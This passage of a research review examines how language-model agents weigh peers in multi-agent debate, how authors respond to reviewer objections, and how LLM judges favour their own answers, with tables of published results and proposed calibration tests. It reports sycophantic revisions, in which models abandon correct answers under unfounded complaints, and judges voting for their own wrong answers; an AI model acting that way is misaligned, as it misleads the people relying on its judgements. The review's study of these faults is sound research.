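After three rounds, debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers for Qwen and Gemma, and 0.5 points for Llama, which was within the margin of error. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common than in the control. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without communication. Agents that weigh one another's evidence correctly will also agree more, including on wrong answers, so the extra unanimous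 errors don't show a fault in any agent. They do make unanimity after a debate weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, added a control for the effect of reading a long prompt. Groups of ten copies of a model either debated for three rounds, revised their own answers alone, or read reasoning about unrelated problems. These are the accuracies of the groups' votes:

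| Task | Model | Alone | Unrelated reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult arithmetic | Qwen2.5 7B | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| | Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Difficult exam questions | Qwen2.5 7B | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| | Ministral 3 8B | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

Debate was never more accurate than working alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. For Llama, the differences in accuracy were within the margin of error.

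In the arithmetic debates, Ministral abandoned 70% of its right answers and corrected only 11% of its wrong ones. Much of the damage seems to have come from distraction, since unrelated reasoning alone accounted for 17 of the 28 points that Ministral lost. Deference should have raised agreement within the group, but the agents agreed less in debate (42%) than when they worked alone (55%). The arithmetic runs also limited each reply to 350 tokens, which may have cut some answers short.

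Qwen's results fit excessive following better, because debate increased agreement among its agents while reducing accuracy. But a group's vote can get worse even when every member benefits from its peers. If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78% of the time. If debate raises each agent to 75% but makes them all give the same answer, the vote falls to 75%. To show that the agents followed too readily, researchers would have to compare each agent's accuracy with and without peers.

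### When strength changes the result

The gains from debate were much larger on Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles. Group accuracy rose from 17% to 69% on puzzles with four characters and from 3% to 36% on puzzles with eight. But the study had no control condition without peers, and the agents worked through each puzzle again, one character at a time. A separate supervisor model, such as GPT-5, also broke ties. Tie-breaking can't explain why individual accuracy on the smallest puzzles rose from 35% to 77%, but the extra reasoning might. The group's initial accuracy was the strongest predictor of its final accuracy, so debate didn't make up for weak reasoners.

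Mixing strong and weak models can make debate harmful. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran debates among three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On MMLU, an older exam benchmark, the accuracy of three copies of GPT-4o-mini went from 81.4% to 82.2% after debate, a change within the margin of error. The accuracy of one Llama with two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0%.

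The accuracy of a group with one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Mistral agents fell from 65.8% to 58.8% after debate. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.6% and Mistral 34.0%, so the stronger agent should usually have kept its answer. But the debate prompt gave agents no information about how reliable their peers were, and instructed them to use their peers' reasoning as advice. Following the Mistral agents lowered accuracy, but it was miscalibrated only if GPT-4o-mini could have recognised their weakness from what they wrote. Some of the changes may also have been noise, since the agents weren't rerun without peers for comparison.

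Reading a debate can make people more accurate judges without doing the same for some models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to choose between two claims before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The five experiments had 507 participants in total. In the main debate experiment, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop could be due to chance.

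This comparison is uneven because about half the people began with a false belief about the topic, so they had far more to gain than GPT-5.2. Carro and colleagues also used instructions to give models false beliefs. After the debate, accuracy in this condition rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. A model that resists correction in this condition may just be following its instructions.

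Some judges then discussed their verdicts in panels, which is closer to a debate among peers. In panels of three Sonnet 4 copies, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answers, compared with 8% in the majority. Minority judges with a true belief changed their answers more often than those with a false one (29% against 21%), even though they had reported slightly higher confidence. That difference could also be chance, and panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

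*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) likewise found that models' answers in group tasks tracked their peers' answers more closely than people's answers did. Closer tracking is a fault only if the models give their peers more weight than they deserve.

### A payoff that exists only in the prompt

If agents abandon right answers because their choices are noisy, raising the reward for a correct answer should make them do so less often. Suppose an agent with a choice sensitivity (λ) of 5 correctly gives its own answer a 60% chance of being right and a peer's answer 40%. Logit choice predicts that the agent will wrongly follow the peer 27% of the time if a correct answer earns 1 point, but only 2% of the time if it earns 4.

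Higher stakes don't help an agent whose beliefs are wrong. If it mistakenly gives the peer's answer a 60% chance of being right, it follows the peer 73% of the time when the payoff is 1 and 98% of the time when the payoff is 4. Raising the stakes can therefore help distinguish noisy choices from wrong beliefs.

Wynn and colleagues told agents that each correct answer would earn a payoff of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and that their goal was to maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong answers, and in many cases they became more common. If the prompt raised the stakes, the result is evidence against noisy choice as the main cause, and wrong beliefs explain it better.

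But the prompt probably didn't raise the stakes. The original prompts already included a request for correct answers, and the experiment didn't compare a small payoff with a large one. The agents never received a prize, and mentioning one in a prompt doesn't change the sampling temperature. So the result is only weak evidence against noise.

Other experiments suggest that promised rewards have little effect on accuracy. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, and found that promising money had no detectable effect. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, found that tips and threats had no meaningful overall effect on difficult benchmarks, though they changed results sharply on some questions. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), accuracy was 79.1%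 without simulated bets and 81.5% with them, a difference within the margin of error.

Payoffs in prompts can still change what a model does. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna labelled people's occupations from texts that didn't contain enough evidence. Its rate of unsupported labels rose from 17.0% to 29.3% when the prompt offered money for answering instead of abstaining. The model may have treated the offer as an instruction about what kind of answer to give. Wynn and colleagues' payoff was for correct answers, which the agents were already supposed to give, so it may have added no new instruction.

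### Confidence and reliability

Whether an agent should have followed its peers depends on how likely its own answer was to be right and how reliable the peers were. Hao and colleagues recorded the agents' stated confidence, but it was a poor guide to accuracy. On the disputed questions, it averaged about 97%, while only 37% of the first answers were right. An agent with a 97% chance of being right should seldom have given way to a copy of itself, but one with a 37% chance should often have done so, especially when several peers agreed. The same switch can therefore look far too deferential or quite sensible, depending on whether the analyst uses stated confidence or actual accuracy.

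The agents were copies of one model, so they were about equally reliable on average, but any errors they shared would make their agreement weaker evidence that an answer was correct.

Some experiments can find miscalibration without these figures by changing something that carries no evidence. Batra and colleagues, for example, relabelled a peer's response as the agent's own. Hao and colleagues attached different text to a peer's wrong answer, using cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead on them. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64.8% of the time when the peer only asserted it, 78.2% when the peer added generic text that didn't address the question, and 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but wrong argument.

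The generic text gave GPT-4o no reason to trust the answer more, so the 13-point increase suggests miscalibration. But the effect was only about 2 points in two other versions of the experiment, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash became 12 points less likely to adopt the answer. That drop could be sensible, because a peer that offers an empty argument may not have a good one.

If an agent changes how much weight it gives its peers when the evidence hasn't changed, at least one of the two weights must be wrong. Such a test can't show which one, or whether the agent generally trusts its peers too much or too little. To answer that, a debate study would need a no-peer control, a comparison of the agent's confidence with its accuracy, and a measure of the peers' reliability on the same kind of question, including how often they share errors. None of the debate studies here has all three.

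## Reviewers and judges: when the peer objects instead of answering

A peer in a debate offers a rival answer, but a reviewer may report only that the work is wrong. This objection is evidence against the author's answer, but it doesn't favour any particular replacement. The author has to judge how likely the objection is to be correct, then decide whether to recheck the work, revise it or leave it alone.

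### How much an objection should count

The value of an objection depends on three numbers. The reviewer's hit rate (h) is the share of faulty work that it flags, and its false-alarm rate (f) is the share of correct work that it flags. The third number, e, is the share of all the work that is faulty. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of an error by h/f, so the probability that flagged work is wrong is

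eh / (eh + (1−e)f).

Suppose an author agent is right 90% of the time and its reviewer flags 80% of errors. In 100 pieces of work, 10 are wrong and the reviewer flags 8 of them. If it also flags 20% of the correct work, it raises 18 false alarms, and only 8 of its 26 flags are right. A false-alarm rate of 5% makes the same reviewer much more credible:

| | 20% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
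| Factor on the odds of an error | 4 | 16 |
| Chance of an error after a flag | 31% | 64% |
| Chance of an error if the reviewer raises no flag | 2.7% | 2.3% |

An author that rechecked every flag and always judged it correctly would override 69% of flags at the higher false-alarm rate and 36% at the lower one. Overriding most flags can therefore be correct when the reviewer has the higher rate but a mistake when it has the lower one.

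An author shouldn't necessarily change its answer even if that answer has a 64% chance of being wrong. On a four-option question, the answer would still have a 36% chance of being right, against about 21% for each alternative if the remaining probability is evenly spread. A rival answer from an equally credible peer would identify an alternative to switch to, but an objection without one only gives the author a reason to recheck its answer.

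### When a doubtful flag is worth acting on

A recheck is worth doing if it saves more time on average than it takes. The average saving is the chance of an error, times the chance that the recheck fixes it, times the time lost if the error stays in. Suppose an undetected error wastes an hour later on, and a five-minute recheck fixes half of all errors without breaking correct work. After a flag that is right 31% of the time, the recheck saves about 9 minutes on average, so the author should do it even though the flag is probably wrong. Without any review, it would save 3 minutes, which is less than the recheck takes.

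If flags are right less than 5% of the time, the same recheck saves at most 1.5 minutes on average. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the software project curl stopped paying rewards for reported security flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. A missed security flaw can do far more harm than the loss of an hour's work, but each report takes a maintainer time to investigate.

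Revising without a recheck is riskier. If every change to a correct answer makes it wrong, obeying a flag that is right 64% of the time raises accuracy only if more than 56% of revisions to wrong answers succeed. Obeying a flag that is right 31% of the time would lower accuracy even if all of those revisions succeeded. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) examined revisions in debates and self-correction across 14 combinations of model, task and method. The new answer was wrong 53% to 94% of the time. At those rates, an author would lose accuracy by obeying even the better reviewer in the example without rechecking.

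An objection that names a specific fault is more useful than one that doesn't, because the author can test it. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including reviewers whose job was to refute such claims, all wrongly agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a particular security flaw. A single test finally ruled it out.

### How often real reviewers are right

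Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured both rates for three reviewers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Each reviewer then accepted or rejected the same solutions, and the author revised rejected ones once. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest reviewer, rejected only two solutions and changed no final answers. The table shows the other two alongside a verifier from *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), which checked the completed work of agents on simulated retail tasks. The last column assumes that the hit and false-alarm rates stay the same when only 10% of the work is wrong:

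| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flags that were right | Flags that would be right at 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini reviewing itself | 85% | 35% | 69% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-20b reviewing Gemini | 56% | 2% | 96% | 76% |
| Retail verifier | 61% | 17% | 84% | 28% |

The self-reviewer caught the most errors, but its flags were the least reliable. Self-review raised final accuracy from 52% to 58%, which is within the margin of error. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, accuracy rose to 64%. That model raised one false alarm in 52 correct answers, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 10%. At that rate, only 38% of its flags would be right in the last column.

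The retail verifier's flags were usually right mainly because 60% of the tasks had gone wrong. When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms, even from a good reviewer. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for fabricated citations, estimates that if 2% of entries are fabricated, the best independent verifier's flags are right only about 16% of the time.

*E-valuator* (2025) limits the rate at which a verifier flags correct work. This helps only if the verifier flags faulty work at a rate well above that limit, since a verifier that flags 5% of correct work and 5% of faulty work provides no information.

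A published "false-positive rate" may be the share of flags that are wrong, rather than a measure of false alarms in this sense. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses the term this way. When GPT-5.5 reviewed machine-learning papers with a more structured prompt, its wrong flags fell from 12 to 9, but the reported rate rose from 9% to 13% because its total flags fell from 131 to 69.

### Code reviewers and faulty answer keys

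Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had five models judge whether short programs met their requirements. The models often rejected programs that the benchmarks listed as correct, especially when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix, which led them to reject 60.7% of these programs on average. If 10% of programs were faulty and these reviewers caught every one, only about 15% of their flags would be right, and a programmer would have good reason to ignore most of them.

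Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models, and the figure fell to 20.3% under the original scoring. Errors in the benchmarks caused much of the remaining 20.3%. One set of tests never ran its own checks, and some programs labelled correct had real defects, so reviewers that spotted those defects were scored as raising false alarms. With corrected labels, the false-alarm rate was 5.9% when reviewers had to give an explanation and a fix, and 3.7% when they gave only a verdict. They missed about 1% of faulty programs either way.

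At a 10% error rate, 65% of flags with explanations would be right, compared with 75% of flags without them. The explanations may still be worth the extra false alarms. When a reviewer correctly rejected a program, its proposed fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time, far above the 56% needed in the earlier example. An author that learned from the original study to ignore model reviewers would now be badly miscalibrated, at least on short programs like these.

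Reviews of real projects include many objections that aren't about correctness. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) found that developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments from the review tool CodeRabbit. Some of the rejected comments were false alarms, but others were redundant or outside the scope of the change, so the rejection rate isn't the false-alarm rate.

### Authors that ignore objections

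In Tanveer's self-review condition, the author kept its answer after 15 of 18 false flags. The three answers it changed all became wrong. If it had changed its answer after every false flag, and every change had made the answer wrong, final accuracy would have been 43% instead of 58%.

Tanveer attributes the author's resistance to "revision inertia", but the same author changed its answer after 32 of 41 correct flags. An author that was only reluctant to revise would have ignored correct and incorrect flags at about the same rate. The author may have recognised the better objections, or its wrong answers may have been less stable to begin with. A no-peer control would help separate these explanations.

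*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more convincing case of agents giving a peer too little weight. It compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 olympiad problems. One was a pipeline in which a reviewer sent its objections to a solver, and the other was a group discussion in which three agents had to approve a shared answer.

| | Pipeline | Group discussion |
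|---|---|---|
| Objections that pointed to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Answers that changed after a correct objection | 34% | 94% |
| Correct answers kept after a false objection | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

Objections were more reliable in the pipeline than in the discussion, but the pipeline's solver gave them less weight. Assuming that any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, revising after every objection would raise accuracy if more than 16% of attempted repairs succeeded. About 21% of the solver's attempts did, which suggests that it should have revised more often. The margin is small, though, and the answers it left alone may have been harder to repair. The approval rules also explain part of the difference between the two setups, because an agent in the discussion couldn't submit an answer while another objected.

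The solver did worse when it had to acknowledge each objection. It changed its answer after only 17.5% of correct objections, and final accuracy fell to 82.5%. The solver could follow the instruction by mentioning the objection without changing its answer.

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models feedback only after a wrong answer, so the reviewer's false-alarm rate was no reason to doubt its objections. The feedback model could also see the correct answer. After up to ten attempts, the models still fell short of the accuracy that full use of the feedback would have allowed. Some of the shortfall was probably inability, since a model can accept that its calculation is wrong and still be unable to do it correctly. But on multiple-choice questions, models often returned to options that the feedback had already ruled out, and avoiding those options takes no extra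 skill.

Prompts can encourage such resistance. In *MARS* (2025), a reviewer advises an author, and the prompt tells the author to revise only if it strongly agrees with the advice. This instruction suits a reviewer with Tanveer's 35% false-alarm rate much better than one with a 2% rate.

### Authors that give in

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested the opposite fault in five Gemini models. The models judged whether a code change met each of its requirements, then received a complaint that identified no failing case. They reversed 12.2% of their correct judgements that a requirement was met. Their confidence fell about equally whether the code was right or wrong.

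An objection with no details tells the agent nothing about which parts are faulty, so Bayes' rule requires confidence to fall roughly equally across all of them. How far it should fall depends on how often users complain without cause. The reversals alone therefore don't show that the models gave the complaint too much weight.

A second experiment provides better evidence. The models had to defend or revise 75 sound reports and 25 flawed ones. In two conditions, they listed their main claims and their confidence in each, and followed the same rule about when to revise. The conditions differed only in whether they wrote the list before or after reading the complaint:

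| | Sound reports spoiled | Flawed reports fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 55% | 96% |
| List written after the complaint | 45% | 96% |
| List written before the complaint | 12% | 92% |

The timing of the list is not evidence of whether a complaint is justified, so the large difference suggests miscalibration. Bui also weighs the two errors by the harm they do. If mistaken and valid complaints are equally common, writing no list is better than writing one first only if a missed defect is about 11 times as harmful as a spoiled report. That threshold is very uncertain because it rests on a difference of one flawed report fixed.

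Instructing the models to be stubborn worked less well. Stronger instructions made them resist more mistaken hints, but also reject more valid ones.

### Judges that prefer their own answers

A judge chooses between finished answers, and one of them may be its own. If it usually picks its own, it may be biased, or its answers may be better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* by using mathematics, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Eleven models each compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, without model names.

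The researchers then took the questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct, and calculated two figures:

- Legitimate self-preference is the share of the judge's votes for itself that were correct.
- Harmful self-preference is how often the judge voted for itself when its own answer was wrong and the other was right.

When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers to the mathematics questions against a peer's, 97% of its votes for itself were correct, but it also voted for itself in 86% of the cases where its answer was wrong. Both figures can be high because its answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it votes for itself in all 96. If it also votes for itself in 86% of the other four, about 97% of its votes for itself are still correct.

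This is close to the distinction between rational discounting and miscalibration, but "harmful" here depends on the answer key. A judge that knows it is right in 96% of disagreements, but can't tell which ones it gets wrong, should choose its own answer every time. It would score 100% on harmful self-preference without being miscalibrated. The measure indicates a fault only to the extent that the judge could have recognised its mistakes. Some judges apparently could, because harmful self-preference fell when they reasoned before voting, and fell most in models trained to reason at length.

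Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested whether judges vote for their own wrong answers because they wrote them. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that votes for both equally often is bad at judging that question, but it isn't favouring itself. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

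Some bias remained. On the mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54% of the time, 20 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers, although this result comes from only 20 questions. Llama 3.1 8B showed no such excess. Reasoning before the vote helped less consistently than Chen and colleagues had found, and sometimes increased a model's preference for its own answers.

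A judge could favour its own wrong answer without recognising it as its own, by repeating the reasoning that produced it. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and found similar but less precise results. Two models can still reach the same answer by different arguments, so the remaining preference could reflect familiar reasoning more than authorship.

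Hiding the authors' names does little about either cause. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Showing the names reduced this gap by about 8%. Part of the gap may be honest disagreement about medicine, since the outside judges can also be wrong.

Self-preference also depends on the task. In Tanveer's experiment, Gemini rejected 35% of its own correct answers when its job was to find errors. The same model might therefore judge its own work too harshly as a reviewer and too generously as a judge, so each role needs its own test.

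## Tests that separate the explanations

Each explanation for how an agent treats its peers predicts a different response when an experimenter changes one thing at a time. The eight steps proposed below use those differences. Researchers have tried most of the steps separately, but no study discussed here has run all eight on one agent.

1. Ask the agent each question several times without peers, to measure its accuracy, confidence and stability.
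2. Measure each peer's reliability on similar questions, and how often the peers share errors.
3. Give the agent these records and ask how likely each peer is to be right.
4. Vary the peers' reliability and plot how often the agent follows them.
5. Swap the labels on the answers, including presenting the agent's own answer as a peer's.
6. Add copies of a peer's answer, and in some runs say that they are copies.
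7. Change the sampling temperature.
8. Fit a model of each explanation to part of the data, and compare the models' predictions for the rest.

### Four agents that an average can't tell apart

Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time on two-option questions and disagrees with peers that are right 60%, 80% or 95% of the time, with errors independent of its own. An ideal agent would keep its answer against the 60% peer, follow the 95% peer, and do either with the 80% peer. Real agents are noisier, so let the log-odds of following a peer be λ times the peer's log-odds of being right minus the agent's own.

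The table shows four such agents. One of them trusts all its peers equally, as if each were right 82% of the time. Another halves the log-odds of every peer's answer, which is a peer weight of 0.5. The "no peer" column is the chance that the agent changes its answer when it simply reconsiders:

| Agent | No peer | 60% peer | 80% peer | 95% peer | Average with peers | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
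| Correct beliefs, λ = 1 | 20% | 27% | 50% | 83% | 53% | 80% |
| Equal trust in all peers, λ = 1 | 20% | 53% | 53% | 53% | 53% | None |
| Halved peer evidence, λ = 1 | 20% | 23% | 33% | 52% | 36% | 94% |
| Correct beliefs, λ = 0.5 | 33% | 38% | 50% | 69% | 52% | 80% |

Three of these agents have almost the same average, so a study that reported only averages would miss that one of them can't tell a good peer from a bad one. Plotting the rates against peer reliability shows the problem, because that agent's curve is flat.

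The slope alone isn't enough either. Raising the peer's log-odds by 1 raises the log-odds of following by 0.5 for both the agent that halves peer evidence and the agent with λ = 0.5. But the agent that halves peer evidence follows half the time when the peer is 94% reliable, compared with 80% for the agent with λ = 0.5. The no-peer rerun also separates them, because the agent with λ = 0.5 is noisier and changes its answer more often even without a peer.

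Choices alone still can't distinguish underrating a peer from overrating oneself. An agent with λ = 0.5 that doubled its own log-odds would match the agent that halves peer evidence in every column, but it would report 94% confidence in its own answers instead of 80%.

### How many disagreements the test needs

An agent with correct beliefs would be expected to follow the 80% peer in 50% of their disagreements, and an agent that gives the peer's evidence half its proper weight would be expected to do so in 33%. With about 70 independent disagreements, an experimenter has an 80% chance of distinguishing a 33% rate from the predicted 50% at the usual 5% significance level. The agent and this peer disagree on 32% of questions, so the test needs about 220 questions. Detecting the same difference between two agents takes about 140 disagreements for each.

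The test needs far fewer disagreements when the peer is more accurate. With the 95% peer, the predictions are 83% and 52%, so about 20 disagreements are enough. With the 60% peer, they are 27% and 23%, so the test would need about 1,000. Testing an agent only against weak peers will therefore show little about whether it underrates good ones.

Rerunning one question many times doesn't produce independent disagreements, because an agent tends to respond to the same question in the same way. If reruns of a question have a correlation of 0.5, then by the earlier formula for the effective number of independent peers, 70 disagreements from ten reruns of each of seven questions carry as much information as about 13 independent ones.

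The figure of 70 also holds only if the experimenter knows the peer's reliability exactly. A peer that gets 80 of 100 questions right could plausibly have a true reliability from 71% to 87%. Over that range, the correct following rate for an agent with λ = 1 runs from 38% to 62%. With 400 questions, the range for the following rate narrows to 44% to 56%. Measuring the peer can therefore take more questions than measuring the agent.

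### Confidence, reliability and belief

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) combined more of these steps than most studies. The researchers asked Gemma 3 12B which of two figures was a city's latitude. They measured its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy as closely as possible. They then told the model that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had agreed or disagreed with it. In a control condition, they withheld the other model's answer. They also showed Gemma its own first answer in only half the conditions.

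When the prompt hid both answers, the model's average confidence on the second attempt was within 0.1 percentage points of what it should have been. The two-stage procedure itself therefore did little to distort the model's confidence. A no-peer control needs to establish this before any distortion can be attributed to the peers.

To tell whether a model trusts its peers too much or too little, an experimenter has to measure both the model's confidence and the peers' verified competence. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) illustrates why. It gave models wrong suggestions from sources described as 20%, 50% or 90% reliable. Gemma's rate of following them rose from 1% to 59% across that range and Claude's from 3% to 20%, while GPT-5.4's changed little. GPT-5.4's result doesn't necessarily mean it ignores reliability, because a model that is 99% sure of its answer should keep it even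 when a 90% reliable source disagrees. The paper notes that judging whether the models trusted the sources too much would require both measurements.

Once the experimenter has those measurements, asking the agent what it believes can separate a wrong belief from a failure to use a correct one. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, did this with 13 models and 132 news outlets. A model answered a numerical question, learned that an outlet had given a different figure, and answered again. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.03 with the outlet's reliability, as rated by outside experts and organisations. In another condition, the models rated each outlet before updating:

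| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Models' ratings and outside ratings | 0.41 |
| Size of update and outside ratings | 0.09 |
| Size of update and models' own ratings | 0.46 |

The models misjudged the outlets and made only partial use of their own judgements, so better ratings would fix only part of the problem. These correlations aren't the weights models give their peers, though. The researchers assigned true and false figures to outlets without regard to reliability, and a model that knows a figure is wrong should ignore it even if it comes from a good newspaper.

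An experimenter can also infer the belief from the agent's behaviour. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a reporter draws a chip from one of two urns and tells the model its colour. The model doesn't know that the reporter is truthful 80% of the time. If red chips make up a share p of the red urn and 1−p of the blue one, a report of "red" from a reporter who is truthful with probability q should raise the log-odds of the red urn by

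log( ((1−p) + q(2p−1)) / (p − q(2p−1)) ).

With p at 70%, the shift should be 0.85 if the reporter is always truthful and 0.49 if the reporter is truthful 80% of the time. A model that shifts by 0.49 is therefore treating the reporter as 80% truthful, provided it also uses its own chips correctly. This method is useful when an agent might just repeat the reliability stated in the prompt.

### Curves and labels

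Kumaran and colleagues' data give crossing points for Gemma when it couldn't see its first answer. They show how confident it had to be before it resisted an opposing adviser half the time:

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence at which Gemma followed half the time | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 50% |
| 60% | 92% | 60% |
| 70% | 96% | 70% |

Gemma either treated an adviser that did no better than chance as if it were right 77% of the time, or gave its own view too little weight. Opposing advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule required. Agreeing advice moved it 1.1 times as far, so a test that used only agreeing advisers would have found almost no overreaction.

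Showing the model its first answer made it look stubborn instead. It followed opposing advice 39% of the time when it could see that answer, compared with 85% when the answer was hidden. Over all the conditions, it changed its answer 13% of the time with the answer visible and 33% with it hidden. Kumaran and colleagues then showed the model the same answer but credited it to another model. The model now changed its answer 31% of the time, close to the 33% when the answer was hidden, so the resistance came from the answer being labelled as the model's own, not from its text.

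But the model wasn't copying whatever appeared under its own name. When the researchers replaced its answer with the wrong one on questions about which of two numbers was even, it rejected that answer 75% of the time, while it changed its real answer only 9% of the time.

A full label test would show the agent its own answer and a peer's, each under both names. Comparing the same text under two names measures the effect of the label, and comparing two texts under one name measures the effect of the content. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) gives this a simple form. In its model, the gap between an agent's tendencies to adopt a peer's answer and to keep its own depends on two terms:

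(belief in the peer's answer − belief in its own) + (weight on the peer's name − weight on its own name).

Removing the names removes the second term, so the change in the gap measures the bias. The experimenter should leave any track records in place, because they are evidence and the names alone may not be.

In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026), attributing a message to a teammate, a tool or nobody had no significant effect on three models answering open-ended questions. The models did follow the messages, though. In 49 of the 51 cases where a right answer became wrong, the new answer was the peer's specific mistake. Random instability would rarely produce that match, so open-ended questions are a good way to distinguish models following a peer from random changes in their answers.

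### Copies that the agent knows are copies

If two 80%-accurate peers both disagree with an agent that is also 80% accurate, and the peers worked independently, an agent with correct beliefs and λ = 1 should follow them 80% of the time. If one peer copied the other, it should follow them 50% of the time. An agent that counts copies as new evidence follows them 80% of the time in both cases, even when the prompt identifies the copy.

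Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, ran a version of this test with news reports. Four models judged 80 false claims about invented people, so they had no knowledge of their own to use. In some runs, a note said that the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The table gives the share of claims that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with the note |
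|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The note should return acceptance to about the level for one report. Llama and phi4 mostly ignored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most strongly, but its acceptance rate fell from 64% with one report to 0% with three reports and the note. It seems to have treated the note as a reason to distrust the story rather than as information about the number of sources. Without the single-report condition, the 0% would look like perfect handling of copies.

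In the same experiment, when the three copies came from a single outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Llama was apparently responding to the number of outlets rather than the number of reports. An experimenter should therefore vary the number of names separately from the number of answers.

In a harder version, the agent would have to discover the copying itself. Zhang and Sarkar showed models 30 past choices by an opponent with a known depth of reasoning, and used logit noise to control how clearly those choices revealed that depth. The same design could show an agent 30 past rounds in which one peer usually repeats another's answer, including its mistakes. Nobody seems to have tried this with peers' answers to factual questions.

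### Temperature and fitted models

If noise comes from the final choice, raising the temperature should flatten the curve without moving the crossing point. For the agent that halves peer evidence, cutting λ from 1 to 0.5 would change how often it follows its peer from 23%, 33% and 52% to 36%, 41% and 51%. The peer would still have to be 94% accurate for the agent to follow it half the time. If the crossing point does move with temperature, that suggests the temperature change has also affected the agent's reasoning or beliefs.

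Huang and colleagues found roughly the expected effect on λ in GPT-4o-mini, but the test doesn't work equally well on every model. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), GPT-4o chose the better gamble less consistently as its temperature rose from 0 to 1.5. Claude's temperature stops at 1, and the Claude experiment could reliably detect only an effect larger than GPT-4o's, so its finding no effect is only weak evidence that Claude lacks one. The paper also warns that temperature isn't equivalent across providers, so the same setting may produce different amounts of noise.

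The last step fits all the explanations to the same data. One simple model makes the log-odds of following equal to

λ(w·n·x_peer − x_own) + b.

Here x_own and x_peer are the log-odds from the first two steps, w is the weight on peers, n is the number of independent answers the agent thinks it has seen, and b is the effect of a label. An agent with correct beliefs and noisy choices has w = 1, the correct n and b = 0, so the experimenter fits only λ. Fitting w as well allows for the agent attributing the wrong sensitivity to its peers, fitting n allows for limited depth, and fitting b allows for label effects. The simplest model is nested in each of the others, meaning that it is a special case of them.

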